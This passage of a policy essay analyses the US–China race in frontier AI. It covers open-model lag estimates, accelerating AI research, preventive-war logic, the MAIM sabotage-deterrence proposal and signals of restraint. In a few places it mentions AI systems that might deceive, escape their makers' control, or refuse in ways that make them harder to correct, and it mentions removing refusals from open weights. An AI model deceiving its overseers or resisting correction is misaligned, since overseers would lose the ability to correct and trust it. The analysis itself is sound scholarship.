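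| Estimate | Date | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

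The lag in cybersecurity seems longer than the lag in general ability, though the evidence is mixed. In a British and American assessment in July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. The model matched an American model from December in general ability and one from February in hacking.

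Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 standard tests and estimates that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions and 4 to 6 months on those with public ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, sometimes by accident, because the questions are on the internet.

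A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. In June, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index. A closed model had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model was by then at 60. Epoch AI therefore also reports the gap in points. It averaged 8 points in the first months of 2026, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain would take nearly seven months. Edwards and Emberson put the lag at only four months, partly because they count an open model as having caught up when the closed one isn't significantly better.

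### What the measures leave out

All these estimates measure from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Ergo's 177 days are counted from the release of Claude Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since early April. Ergo was about eight months behind those partners, and further behind Anthropic's own staff, who had the model before them.

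The lag of open-weight models is also not the same as China's lag, because Chinese companies may keep their best models private too, and Ergo is American. For a government, the most important comparison is between the best models inside each country's laboratories, but no outsider has the data to make it.

Comparing models also leaves out computing power. Two countries with the same model can have very different capabilities, because one can run many more copies. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but Mozilla's configuration for running it lists 64 or more specialised processors. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top. By Segal's figures, the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that this shortage might keep China uncompetitive even if it had the same models as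 the United States.

The most widely used models may not earn the most revenue. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programmers to hundreds of models, were open-weight, seven of them Chinese. Yet closed providers had taken 96 percent of the revenue there between May and September 2025. A country without the most advanced models could thus still supply the ones that do much of the world's routine work, which would give it some influence over the countries that depend on them.

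### Leads in earlier races

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom looked at earlier races for strategically important technologies and found that the runner-up was typically between a few months and a few years behind. Some well-known dates fit that range:

| Achievement | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
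| Two-stage hydrogen bomb test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, February 1962 | 10 months |

An AI lead of three to eight months is relatively short, but Bostrom argued that the length of a lead means little without knowing how fast AI then advances. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few weeks, a project three months ahead would complete that change before the next project began it. If the change took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. For speeds in between, Bostrom thought either outcome was possible.

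Some leads have lasted far longer. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) give two examples that count against their own argument: leaders have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on chips. They explain that these advantages depend on factories, enormous investment and skills that people learn only by doing the work. AI methods spread more easily, through published papers, access to the models and researchers who change jobs.

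The record so far supports them on methods. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that in December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering, and disclosed little about how it worked. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. The release of o1 had shown competitors that the approach worked, so they could commit effort to it. But although AI methods are easy to copy, modern AI also runs on chips made with those ultraviolet machines, which have proved very hard to copy.

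### Does faster research help one side or both?

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is three months ahead and both sides gain 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the frontier's recent pace. The lead is then about 3.5 points. Now suppose AI doubles the speed of research for one side or both.

| Whose pace doubles | Gap after a year | Time the follower needs to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 3.5 points | 3 months |
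| Both at once | 3.5 points | About 6 weeks |
| The leader's now, the follower's on reaching the leader's present level | 7 points | 3 months |
| The leader's only | 17.5 points | 15 months |

If a breakthrough speeds up only the leader, it gains 28 points in the year while the follower gains 14. The gap grows from 3.5 points to 17.5, which is 15 months of work at the follower's pace, or five times the original lead. If the breakthrough speeds up both, the gap stays at 3.5 points, but the follower can now cover that distance in about six weeks, half the time it needed before.

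The dominance doctrine depends on something like the last row, and is stronger if the leader's pace keeps rising. A doubling of pace is no longer far-fetched, since METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. People still dispute whether followers will get the same acceleration, and how soon.

So far the public lag hasn't grown. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64, although Amodei dates the acceleration to the summer between them. But if the frontier is moving faster, the same number of days covers more progress than it used to. The third row would therefore produce a steady lag in days while the gap in ability widens. Two releases by one company are weak evidence, and they provide no information about the models that American developers have kept private.

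Followers can share in the acceleration by copying. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. The Korea Times reported that on September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models this way.

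Distillation requires access to a model's answers, so competitors can't use it to copy a model that a company keeps for its own research. They may not even know what the model can do. If a company keeps its best model private in this way, its research could speed up while its competitors' research doesn't. Theft could still close the gap, and Arbel and Tokson think security at American AI companies is often too weak to keep out state-sponsored hackers.

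Hiring favours the United States. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Leading Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. A general exodus is therefore unlikely. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, and a single returning researcher can bring back a method that took hundreds of people to develop. American laboratories can also have far more staff, as DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's at the end of 2025, but headcount will matter less as AI does more of the research.

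Chips matter more once AI systems do the research, and they are the best reason to expect progress to speed up more for some developers than for others. A developer can use only as many AI researchers as its chips can run, and it also needs chips to test their ideas. A Chinese company that stole the best American model would still run far fewer copies of it than an American developer could. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian argues that its shortage of advanced chips and memory is what holds it back. How long that shortage lasts depends partly on chip controls.

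Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers could also widen their lead over open ones by continually training models on user feedback, which developers who publish weights for others to run mostly don't see.

But more computing brings diminishing returns. Arbel and Tokson point out that models tend to improve by equal steps each time developers multiply their computing by the same factor. If each step takes ten times as much computing, a fivefold advantage in chips is worth about seven-tenths of a step. They add that a competitor would start catching up as soon as its own AI could improve itself. The third row of the table shows why self-improvement alone isn't enough for the competitor to catch up, unless the leader reaches diminishing returns first or the competitor can copy what the leader has learned.

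### What a lead can be turned into

A lead in AI becomes usable power fastest where the weapon is also software. In early December 2026, US agencies issued a statement on recent advances in codebreaking and cybersecurity, and eight companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197* that some new AI capabilities might be terrifying if closed American models didn't have a large lead. A few months' warning lets banks and ministries replace weak encryption before criminals can break it, but during those months whoever has the capability can read other people's messages.

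Such an advantage ends when a follower becomes good enough, even if the leader is much better by then. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, but Epoch AI found that it could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, had warned that AI was making attacks faster and larger. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think it possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious actors.

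Defeating a nuclear power is much harder. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to make it possible, but Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could do it before the victim noticed and responded. A government can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks so hackers can't reach them, and an attempt to jam every launcher with tiny drones would probably miss some. Even disabling 95 percent of a 600-warhead arsenal could end in disaster, because 30 warheads would remain for retaliation.

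Delaney distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming" one, which would also let a state get its way while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might win a war but lose several cities, and that risk would make its threats less believable and give it a strong reason not to fight. Delaney also thinks a leading state might decide that a conflict with China wasn't worth the lost trade and the resources diverted from its own growth.

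A more basic problem with the military argument, raised in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), is that a small lead in models doesn't explain how a country would overcome a rival's strengths in manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics. If AI became so powerful that none of those strengths mattered, it is hard to see how the leading government could still control it. Nobody has shown that such an AI would be likely to obey its makers, though it is possible.

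A more modest use for a lead is bargaining, but this also depends on how long the lead lasts. A rival that expects to catch up in three months gives up little by refusing a deal. Three months is also a short time for diplomacy. Six months after Washington and Beijing agreed to a dialogue on AI, their incident channel still had no public threshold. A leader would have to negotiate over something that lasts longer than its best model, such as access to chips, or persuade its rival that the gap is about to widen. Persuading the rival of this may produce concessions, but it may also frighten it into drastic action.

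### Spending the lead on caution

A leader can also use its lead to do safety work. Amodei considers a slowdown far more useful now than in 2023, when models were too weak to cheat, deceive or act on their own in ways worth studying.

A three-month lead is too short to provide the extra year or two he hopes for. If the leader stops while its closest follower continues, the follower catches up in three months. If the leader works at half the follower's speed, catching up takes six months, and at three-quarters speed it takes a year. Slowing down less spreads the delay over a longer period, but in each case the leader is delayed by only three months in total. To gain an extra year, the leader needs either a one-year lead or followers that slow down as well.

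If followers are mostly copying, a leader that slows down loses its advantage more slowly than the example suggests, because a developer that relies on distilling American models has less to distil when American companies slow down. For the same reason, racing ahead gains the leader less. Anyone who emphasises the threat of Chinese copying therefore has less reason to worry that caution will erode the American lead, although people in Washington usually treat copying as a reason to go faster.

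Caution can also require a leader to give up the mechanism that might extend its lead. Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself is sensible protection against loss of control, but it would restrict the process that could turn a three-month lead into a fifteen-month one. If the United States adopted such a limit and China did not, China could continue that process without the limit.

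Qian, a researcher at the British research centre GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the American lead would have to be before the government felt able to give up some of it. None had a clear answer. Many wanted stricter export controls and action against distillation so that the United States could get further ahead first. Qian expects that they will never consider the lead large enough, because people who fear China keep finding new reasons to. If American models are ahead, they point to Chinese electricity, engineers or exports. Some of those strengths are real, but few would change who leads at the frontier during a slowdown of a year or so. A government that wants to use its lead for safety would do better to set a number in advance for how large that lead must be.

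### The case that there is nothing to win

Arbel and Tokson argue that competition in AI continues for as long as both sides keep building, unlike the space race, which had an agreed finish, an American flag on the Moon. They therefore reject the assumption that the contest can end, which underlies President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins." They see only a few ways to win permanently: conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research and watch it forever, or threaten it with annihilation until it submits. They think officials who mean any of these by "winning" should say so openly.

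Arbel and Tokson also expect a lead to bring little lasting economic advantage. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so the first large one is hard to displace. This effect is much weaker for AI models. Customers can switch when another model becomes cheaper or better, and laboratories change places in the rankings from month to month. Arbel and Tokson still consider an American lead worth having, much like a lead in any other important industry, but they object to using it as a reason to abandon the usual cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to drugs or cars.

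Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, also rejects the idea of a single race. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the United States and China are following different paths to AI leadership and that neither can achieve true dominance. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests, including contests to adopt AI in national security organisations, spread it through the economy and shape the technology that other countries use. A state with the best model can still lose to one that uses a slightly weaker model in more ministries and factories. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology quoted by the Lowy Institute, similarly argues for building more power stations and reviving American manufacturing. He thinks AI is important but doubts that it will bring a decisive strategic advantage.

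These arguments are convincing if AI improves steadily, but weaker if one side's research accelerates alone, because a temporary lead can have permanent effects. A leader with a 15-month advantage might use it to cripple its rivals or write rules that outlast the advantage, even if the AI race has no finish line. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei and METR describe, and they acknowledged that compounding self-improvement was the best case for a durable lead.

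Arbel and Tokson also accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they argue that building it before anyone knows how to make it safe would be "collective suicide with extra steps". This is a good reason not to race, but it differs from the claim that there is little to gain. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control could accept everything else they say and still try to build it first. Its rivals would have to judge its intentions without knowing how much progress it had made.

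## Whether rivals would wait while the leader pulls ahead

A government that distrusts the leader can attack while it still has a fair chance of winning, rather than wait to see how the leader uses its advantage. Political scientists explained why a rational government might do this long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### Why a good bargain can fail

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that could foresee its outcome should both prefer to divide the stakes without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One explanation is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to bluff. The other, called the commitment problem, is that nobody can make both sides keep a bargain they prefer to war.

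Suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 in this decade and another worth 1 in the next. They can go to war in either decade. Each side loses 0.1 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. One state is in decline, with a 0.6 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance in the next decade.

If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of getting both prizes. That is worth 1.2, or 1.1 after subtracting the damage from the war. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first prize this decade, which is worth 1. In the next decade it can't credibly threaten to fight, because a 0.1 chance of winning would only just make up for the damage, so the other state can keep the entire second prize. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.0 to the declining state, so it fights.

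The declining state would wait if its chance of winning fell only to 0.3. It could still expect 0.2 from a war in the second decade, so the other state would have to offer it that much to avoid one. Peace would therefore be worth up to 1.2 to the declining state.

Both states lose from the war in the first case. The rising state gets only 0.7 by fighting now. If it gave up the first prize and a tenth of the second, it would keep 0.9, and the declining state would get 1.1, as much as it expects from war. If it gave up slightly more, both would be better off at peace. But by the second decade the rising state could keep that share for itself and the other state would be too weak to stop it, so peace depends on whether someone can guarantee the transfer.

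Two other changes to the example are relevant to AI: a costlier war, and doubt about whether the decline will happen.

| What the declining state expects | War now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Its chance falls only to 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Its chance falls to 0.1, with a guaranteed later share of 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Its chance falls to 0.1, and war costs each side 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
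| Its chance is equally likely to fall to 0.1 or stay at 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.25 |

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can make a peaceful bargain impossible to keep. The same mechanism explains preventive wars, as well as attacks by a side that gains from striking first and fights over territory that would strengthen whoever holds it. More information doesn't solve this problem. In Powell's account, Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted. Similarly, inspectors who showed Beijing exactly how far ahead an American laboratory was might clear up a misunderstanding but still leave Beijing with a reason to attack.

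Powell also describes wars that begin because staying armed indefinitely would cost more than one attempt to remove the threat. If an AI race required a larger data centre every year, a government could conclude that attacking its rival would cost less than keeping up, even if neither side ever got far ahead.

### What a lagging state can do

Belfield, who proposed the international licensing agency, describes three choices for a state that learns a rival will probably be able to deploy very advanced AI within two years. It can accept this, seek an agreement before deployment, or try to coerce the rival into stopping.

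States do sometimes accept a loss of power. The Soviet leadership accepted the end of the Soviet Union without a major war, and Britain let the United States replace it as the leading world power. These cases are only mildly reassuring, because Britain was giving way to an ally and Russia kept its nuclear weapons. A government that expected AI to make its weapons useless would give up much more by doing the same.

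An agreement would have to cover the AI's uses as well as its safety. Everyone would probably accept medical research, but research in fundamental physics might produce new weapons, and even using AI to prevent catastrophes could involve surveillance that other states would resent. The lagging state would also need a way to check that the leader was keeping its word. One possibility is a lock on the chips that requires both governments' permission before a large training run can begin.

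Coercion can start with sanctions and escalate to sabotage and military strikes. Iran's nuclear programme faced years of sanctions, the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked many of its centrifuges, and American air strikes in 2025. The sanctions and sabotage mostly just delayed the programme. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, unlike the United States and China.

Belfield thinks an agreement may be the least bad choice. But a lagging state can also try to catch up, as China is doing. It can do this without trusting the leader or going to war with it, and catching up is most attractive when the lead is short. A plan to lengthen the lead therefore makes the other three choices more important.

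### The trap in the argument for racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against an American race to superintelligence using the assumptions behind it. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. But if China's government believes the same things, it must see an American project as a threat to its existence. It then has a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might hope to keep the conflict small by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, and having these limited options could make an attack more tempting.

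Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war, and each causes trouble for the case for racing:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no need to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. This would be difficult, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
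- China might think it has a good chance of winning. But that requires a close race, in which the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Strong security keeps Chinese spies from stealing the research and erasing the lead. But if China can't keep up by stealing, it has more reason to attack, and moving the work to a few well-guarded sites makes an attack easier because there are fewer targets to hit.

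The argument is strong against someone like Aschenbrenner, who expects a lead of two or three years to overcome nuclear deterrence. It is weaker against people who think a decisive advantage is only possible, since China may have the same doubts. The three conditions may also be only partly met. A rival that is unsure how far ahead the leader is and thinks it has some chance of catching up may have enough reason to wait. In the last row of the table, an even chance that the decline won't happen is enough to keep the peace.

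Solving the technical problem of controlling AGI wouldn't remove this danger. *Against racing to AGI* points out that reliable control would eliminate only one of the risks of a race. Reliable control might even make war more likely, because a rival has more to fear from an AGI that its owner can direct against it.

Katzke and Futerman think governments can escape the trap, because they see the race as a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their numerical example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that the other will.

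That low threshold comes from the small reward for racing alone. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other would hold back. If the lone racer got more than 10, the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma, the model named in the title of RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Which model fits depends on how a government rates its chances of controlling superintelligence and on what it would do with the technology. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) similarly finds that including shared dangers such as misuse and loss of control in the model could create conditions for cooperation.

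Fear of the other side can still outweigh those dangers. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would decide the other way if verification cut its estimate for China below 10 percent.

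They are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to have little connection with the rest of the economy. This has not been true of frontier AI so far. The companies closest to superintelligence sell versions of their frontier models to the public and use the same chips for research and for customers. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but will find it much harder to tell what they are being used for.

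### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that rivals would not wait, and want to base a stable arrangement on this. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly corrupting a training run or, at the extreme, destroying a data centre. States would know this and so would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would have a motive whether or not the leader could control its AI, because either outcome would endanger them. Their proposed strategy combines this deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to remain competitive.

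Sabotage appeals to a declining state because the state loses much less from it than from war. In the two-decade example, an operation that set the state back by 0.02 and prevented the fall in its chance of winning would be better than either fighting or waiting. But sabotage usually causes only a delay, so the state would have to keep repeating it.

Delaney breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true:

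1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
2. China will then take action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplying Delaney's estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that threats or acts of sabotage slow AI down without such a confrontation. The same estimates give about a 17 percent chance that China acts and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome MAIM is supposed to prevent.

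The strongest criticism comes from the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr summarised and extended their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that neither could trust its intelligence about the other's progress enough to justify a war. Neither would have an obvious threshold for attacking, so each would grow more suspicious of the other. The threat of attack might also encourage a country to hurry, because it could prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival struck.

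Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could always retaliate after a first strike, whereas MAIM would require both sides to stay ready to strike first.

Delaney answers the objection about thresholds by pointing out that NATO has never told Russia exactly what a Russian jet must do before a member shoots it down, yet the uncertainty still deters Russia. Saboteurs could also begin with small cyberattacks and escalate gradually, which would show the leader where the limits were and leave time to negotiate. This is plausible for a rival that mainly wants the leader to slow down. But the United States is only a few months ahead of China in public models, so a successful six-month delay could put China in front. The American government would struggle to tell an attack meant to preserve the balance from one meant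 to win the race. China would have to slow down too, and prove it, before its sabotage looked defensive. Delaney expects a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably agree to this.

Making MAIM more stable would also require making AI projects easier to attack. Delaney lists steps that MAIM's supporters might take, such as building data centres far from cities and military bases and keeping security below the highest level so that rivals can see inside. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but weaker security would also help criminals and less careful governments steal the models, which could spread systems that nobody should run.

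### Why an attack may be unlikely

In another RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and colleagues (2025) judge the overall probability of war to be low. They assess the pressure to attack from four factors: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much it would harm the attacker, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely when a state expects a large shift that will expose it to a hostile rival and believes that force can prevent this without too much harm to itself.

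AI only partly meets these conditions. Leaders don't know how large the shift would be or when it would come. Bombs can destroy a data centre, but developers can keep copies of a model elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to build it. Attacking a nuclear power could also bring enormous losses. In the two-decade example, raising war losses from 0.1 to 0.3 is enough to make the declining state wait.

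The study also finds that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from a state trying to prevent one. The commitment problem helps explain this, because a leader whose advantage will fade is a very strong state in decline. Suppose its chance of winning a war is 0.9 now but will fall to 0.5 once its rival catches up. War now is worth 1.7 to the leader and peace at most 1.4, so it has a strong reason to attack. For a laggard whose chance will fall from 0.4 to 0.1, war now is worth only 0.7, and peace could be worth up to 1.0.

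The short leads seen so far are therefore less reassuring than they look. They give China a reason to wait, but a leader that suddenly gained a large, temporary advantage would have a reason to use it quickly. Ikenberry's theory predicts that such a leader would accept binding rules to preserve its influence, but it could also use force to make its advantage last.

On these figures, a leader could also get the laggard to wait by giving it at least 0.7 this decade, whatever happens later. The leader would gain too, since it would keep 0.3 now and everything in the next decade, more than the 1.1 it could expect from war. Because the laggard would receive the concession now, the leader wouldn't have to promise anything and no one would have to act as guarantor. The concession might be access to medicines, chips or scientific results, though chips would also help the laggard catch up. But this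 works only if the laggard is already too weak to expect much from fighting and doesn't fear destruction in the next decade, since no present benefit is likely to compensate a government for that risk.

Other writers are less confident that states would hold back. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war, including that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But it argues that states might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. It argues that this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were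 visibly and rapidly improving itself.

So beliefs matter as much as capabilities. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports that the RAND study finds an attack most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could encourage an attack, but saying little leaves leaders unprepared. A government that dismisses superintelligence will also do little about loss of control. Leaders are becoming less ignorant of superintelligence, however, now that the American and Chinese presidents have named a diplomatic dialogue after it.

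### How Chinese writers read the restrictions

The risk of an attack depends above all on what people in Beijing believe. Li Yan directs the president's office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research institute. Writing about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) sees an "exclusive AI club" that shuts most countries out of frontier technology and preserves the American lead. Li argues that cutting China off from advanced models, chips and technical standards would gravely threaten its national security. On this view, technological independence is a fundamental national interest as well as an economic strategy.

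Li treats a company's choice of customers as part of a Western policy of containment. Chinese military researchers made a similar link earlier, after AlphaGo, a program by Google's British subsidiary DeepMind, mastered the board game Go. They saw the program's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to a study quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). A developer that withholds a model for safety reasons may therefore affect relations between states without intending to. Explaining its reasons won't necessarily help, because a government engaged in containment would give the same explanation.

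Even so, Li recommends building Chinese technology, regulating it well at home and working through international bodies, and doesn't threaten to stop American projects by force. The essay was published in English for foreign readers, so it is weak evidence about military planning, but it is consistent with Mazarr's finding that most accounts of official thinking in China suggest experts there don't see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. They expect a gradual contest in which wide use of AI matters as much as having the best model, and they see open-weight models as a lasting source of influence.

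This is some of the best evidence that China would wait, but it has weaknesses. Mazarr wrote before AI began to speed up its own improvement in summer 2026. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, they could discover late and suddenly that they have fallen behind. Their government might then think it had only weeks to catch up, rather than the years it had expected.

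Chip controls could also undermine China's confidence that it can catch up, which keeps it patient. A Chinese government that expects to match each American model a few months later has little reason to risk a war. Supporters of the coalition of democracies want to extend that lag to a year or two, and the more they succeed, the less reason China has to rely on catching up. Chinese strategists already put great weight on "asymmetric strategic stability", which Katzke and Futerman describe as a balance that depends on both powers remaining vulnerable. A lead that threatened to remove America's vulnerability would seriously concern them even if China's economy were doing well.

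### Promising restraint without a treaty

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do by itself to reassure its rivals. They define "restraint" as choosing not to threaten another state's survival, even if AI would make it easy to do so. They see restraint as serving American interests rather than as a favour to China, because a preventive war would do the United States enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a war.

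Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to a promise of restraint. The first, the "power shift problem", is that a country's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would act if AI freed it from most outside pressure. A penalty that looks large now might be trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer. The second, the "type shift problem", is that the government itself may change. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or the same officials may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

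In research on international relations, a costly signal is an action that makes a promise more believable because it costs something. Patell and Guest compare four kinds:

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
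| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Paying to mobilise troops | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive leader would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | The amount may have to be enormous |

In their model, a leader with aggressive plans gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack. It will therefore copy any reassuring gesture a peaceful leader makes, then break its word once it is strong enough. A pledge can keep the peace only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. With a penalty that large, neither kind of leader would gain by attacking, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces, though it still can't tell.

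In the two-decade example, the rising state gains only 0.1 by breaking its promise, so a penalty slightly above 0.1 would deter it. Control of the world would be worth far more to a government that wanted it, and reputation alone is unlikely to provide a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to Beijing, especially if the United States seemed to benefit.

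Patell and Guest's most interesting suggestion is to put computing power in escrow, held by an independent third party. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely for ordinary work. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay there permanently, so nobody would have to decide when to return them. A dominant United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to defeat the host at the same time as its main target. The penalty wouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill, but no American government is likely to accept this arrangement soon, and Patell and Guest say it is far from obvious that one should.

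A leader could also try to make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a "foreclosure guarantee". American AI systems could be built to lack the abilities needed for domination, or to refuse to use them for it. If rivals could be certain of this, they would no longer need to fear being dominated through American AI. But developers can't yet make AI refuse reliably, and someone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply remove its refusals. Rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed. Even a peaceful research system might invent something that the military could use without further help from AI.

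The guarantee would also have to hold when AI systems build their successors. One idea is to make each system refuse to help create another without the same protection. Even if this reduced the risk of war, it could make AI harder to correct, and the ability to change a system's goals is one of the main safeguards against loss of control. It could also lock in goals that somebody had chosen badly or maliciously.

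Some smaller steps are possible now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. The Pentagon could stop using a waiver that lets it report some secret weapons programmes to only a handful of members of Congress. Congress could also insist on a say before a first strike, though it would need to draft the law carefully. One past bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled attack might involve no soldiers and finish within a day. Presidents also have a record of acting without Congress, and the Trump administration maintained that the 2025 strikes on Iran needed no congressional approval. Some of these reforms could alarm a rival, which might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons are coming.

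### When a promise can be enough

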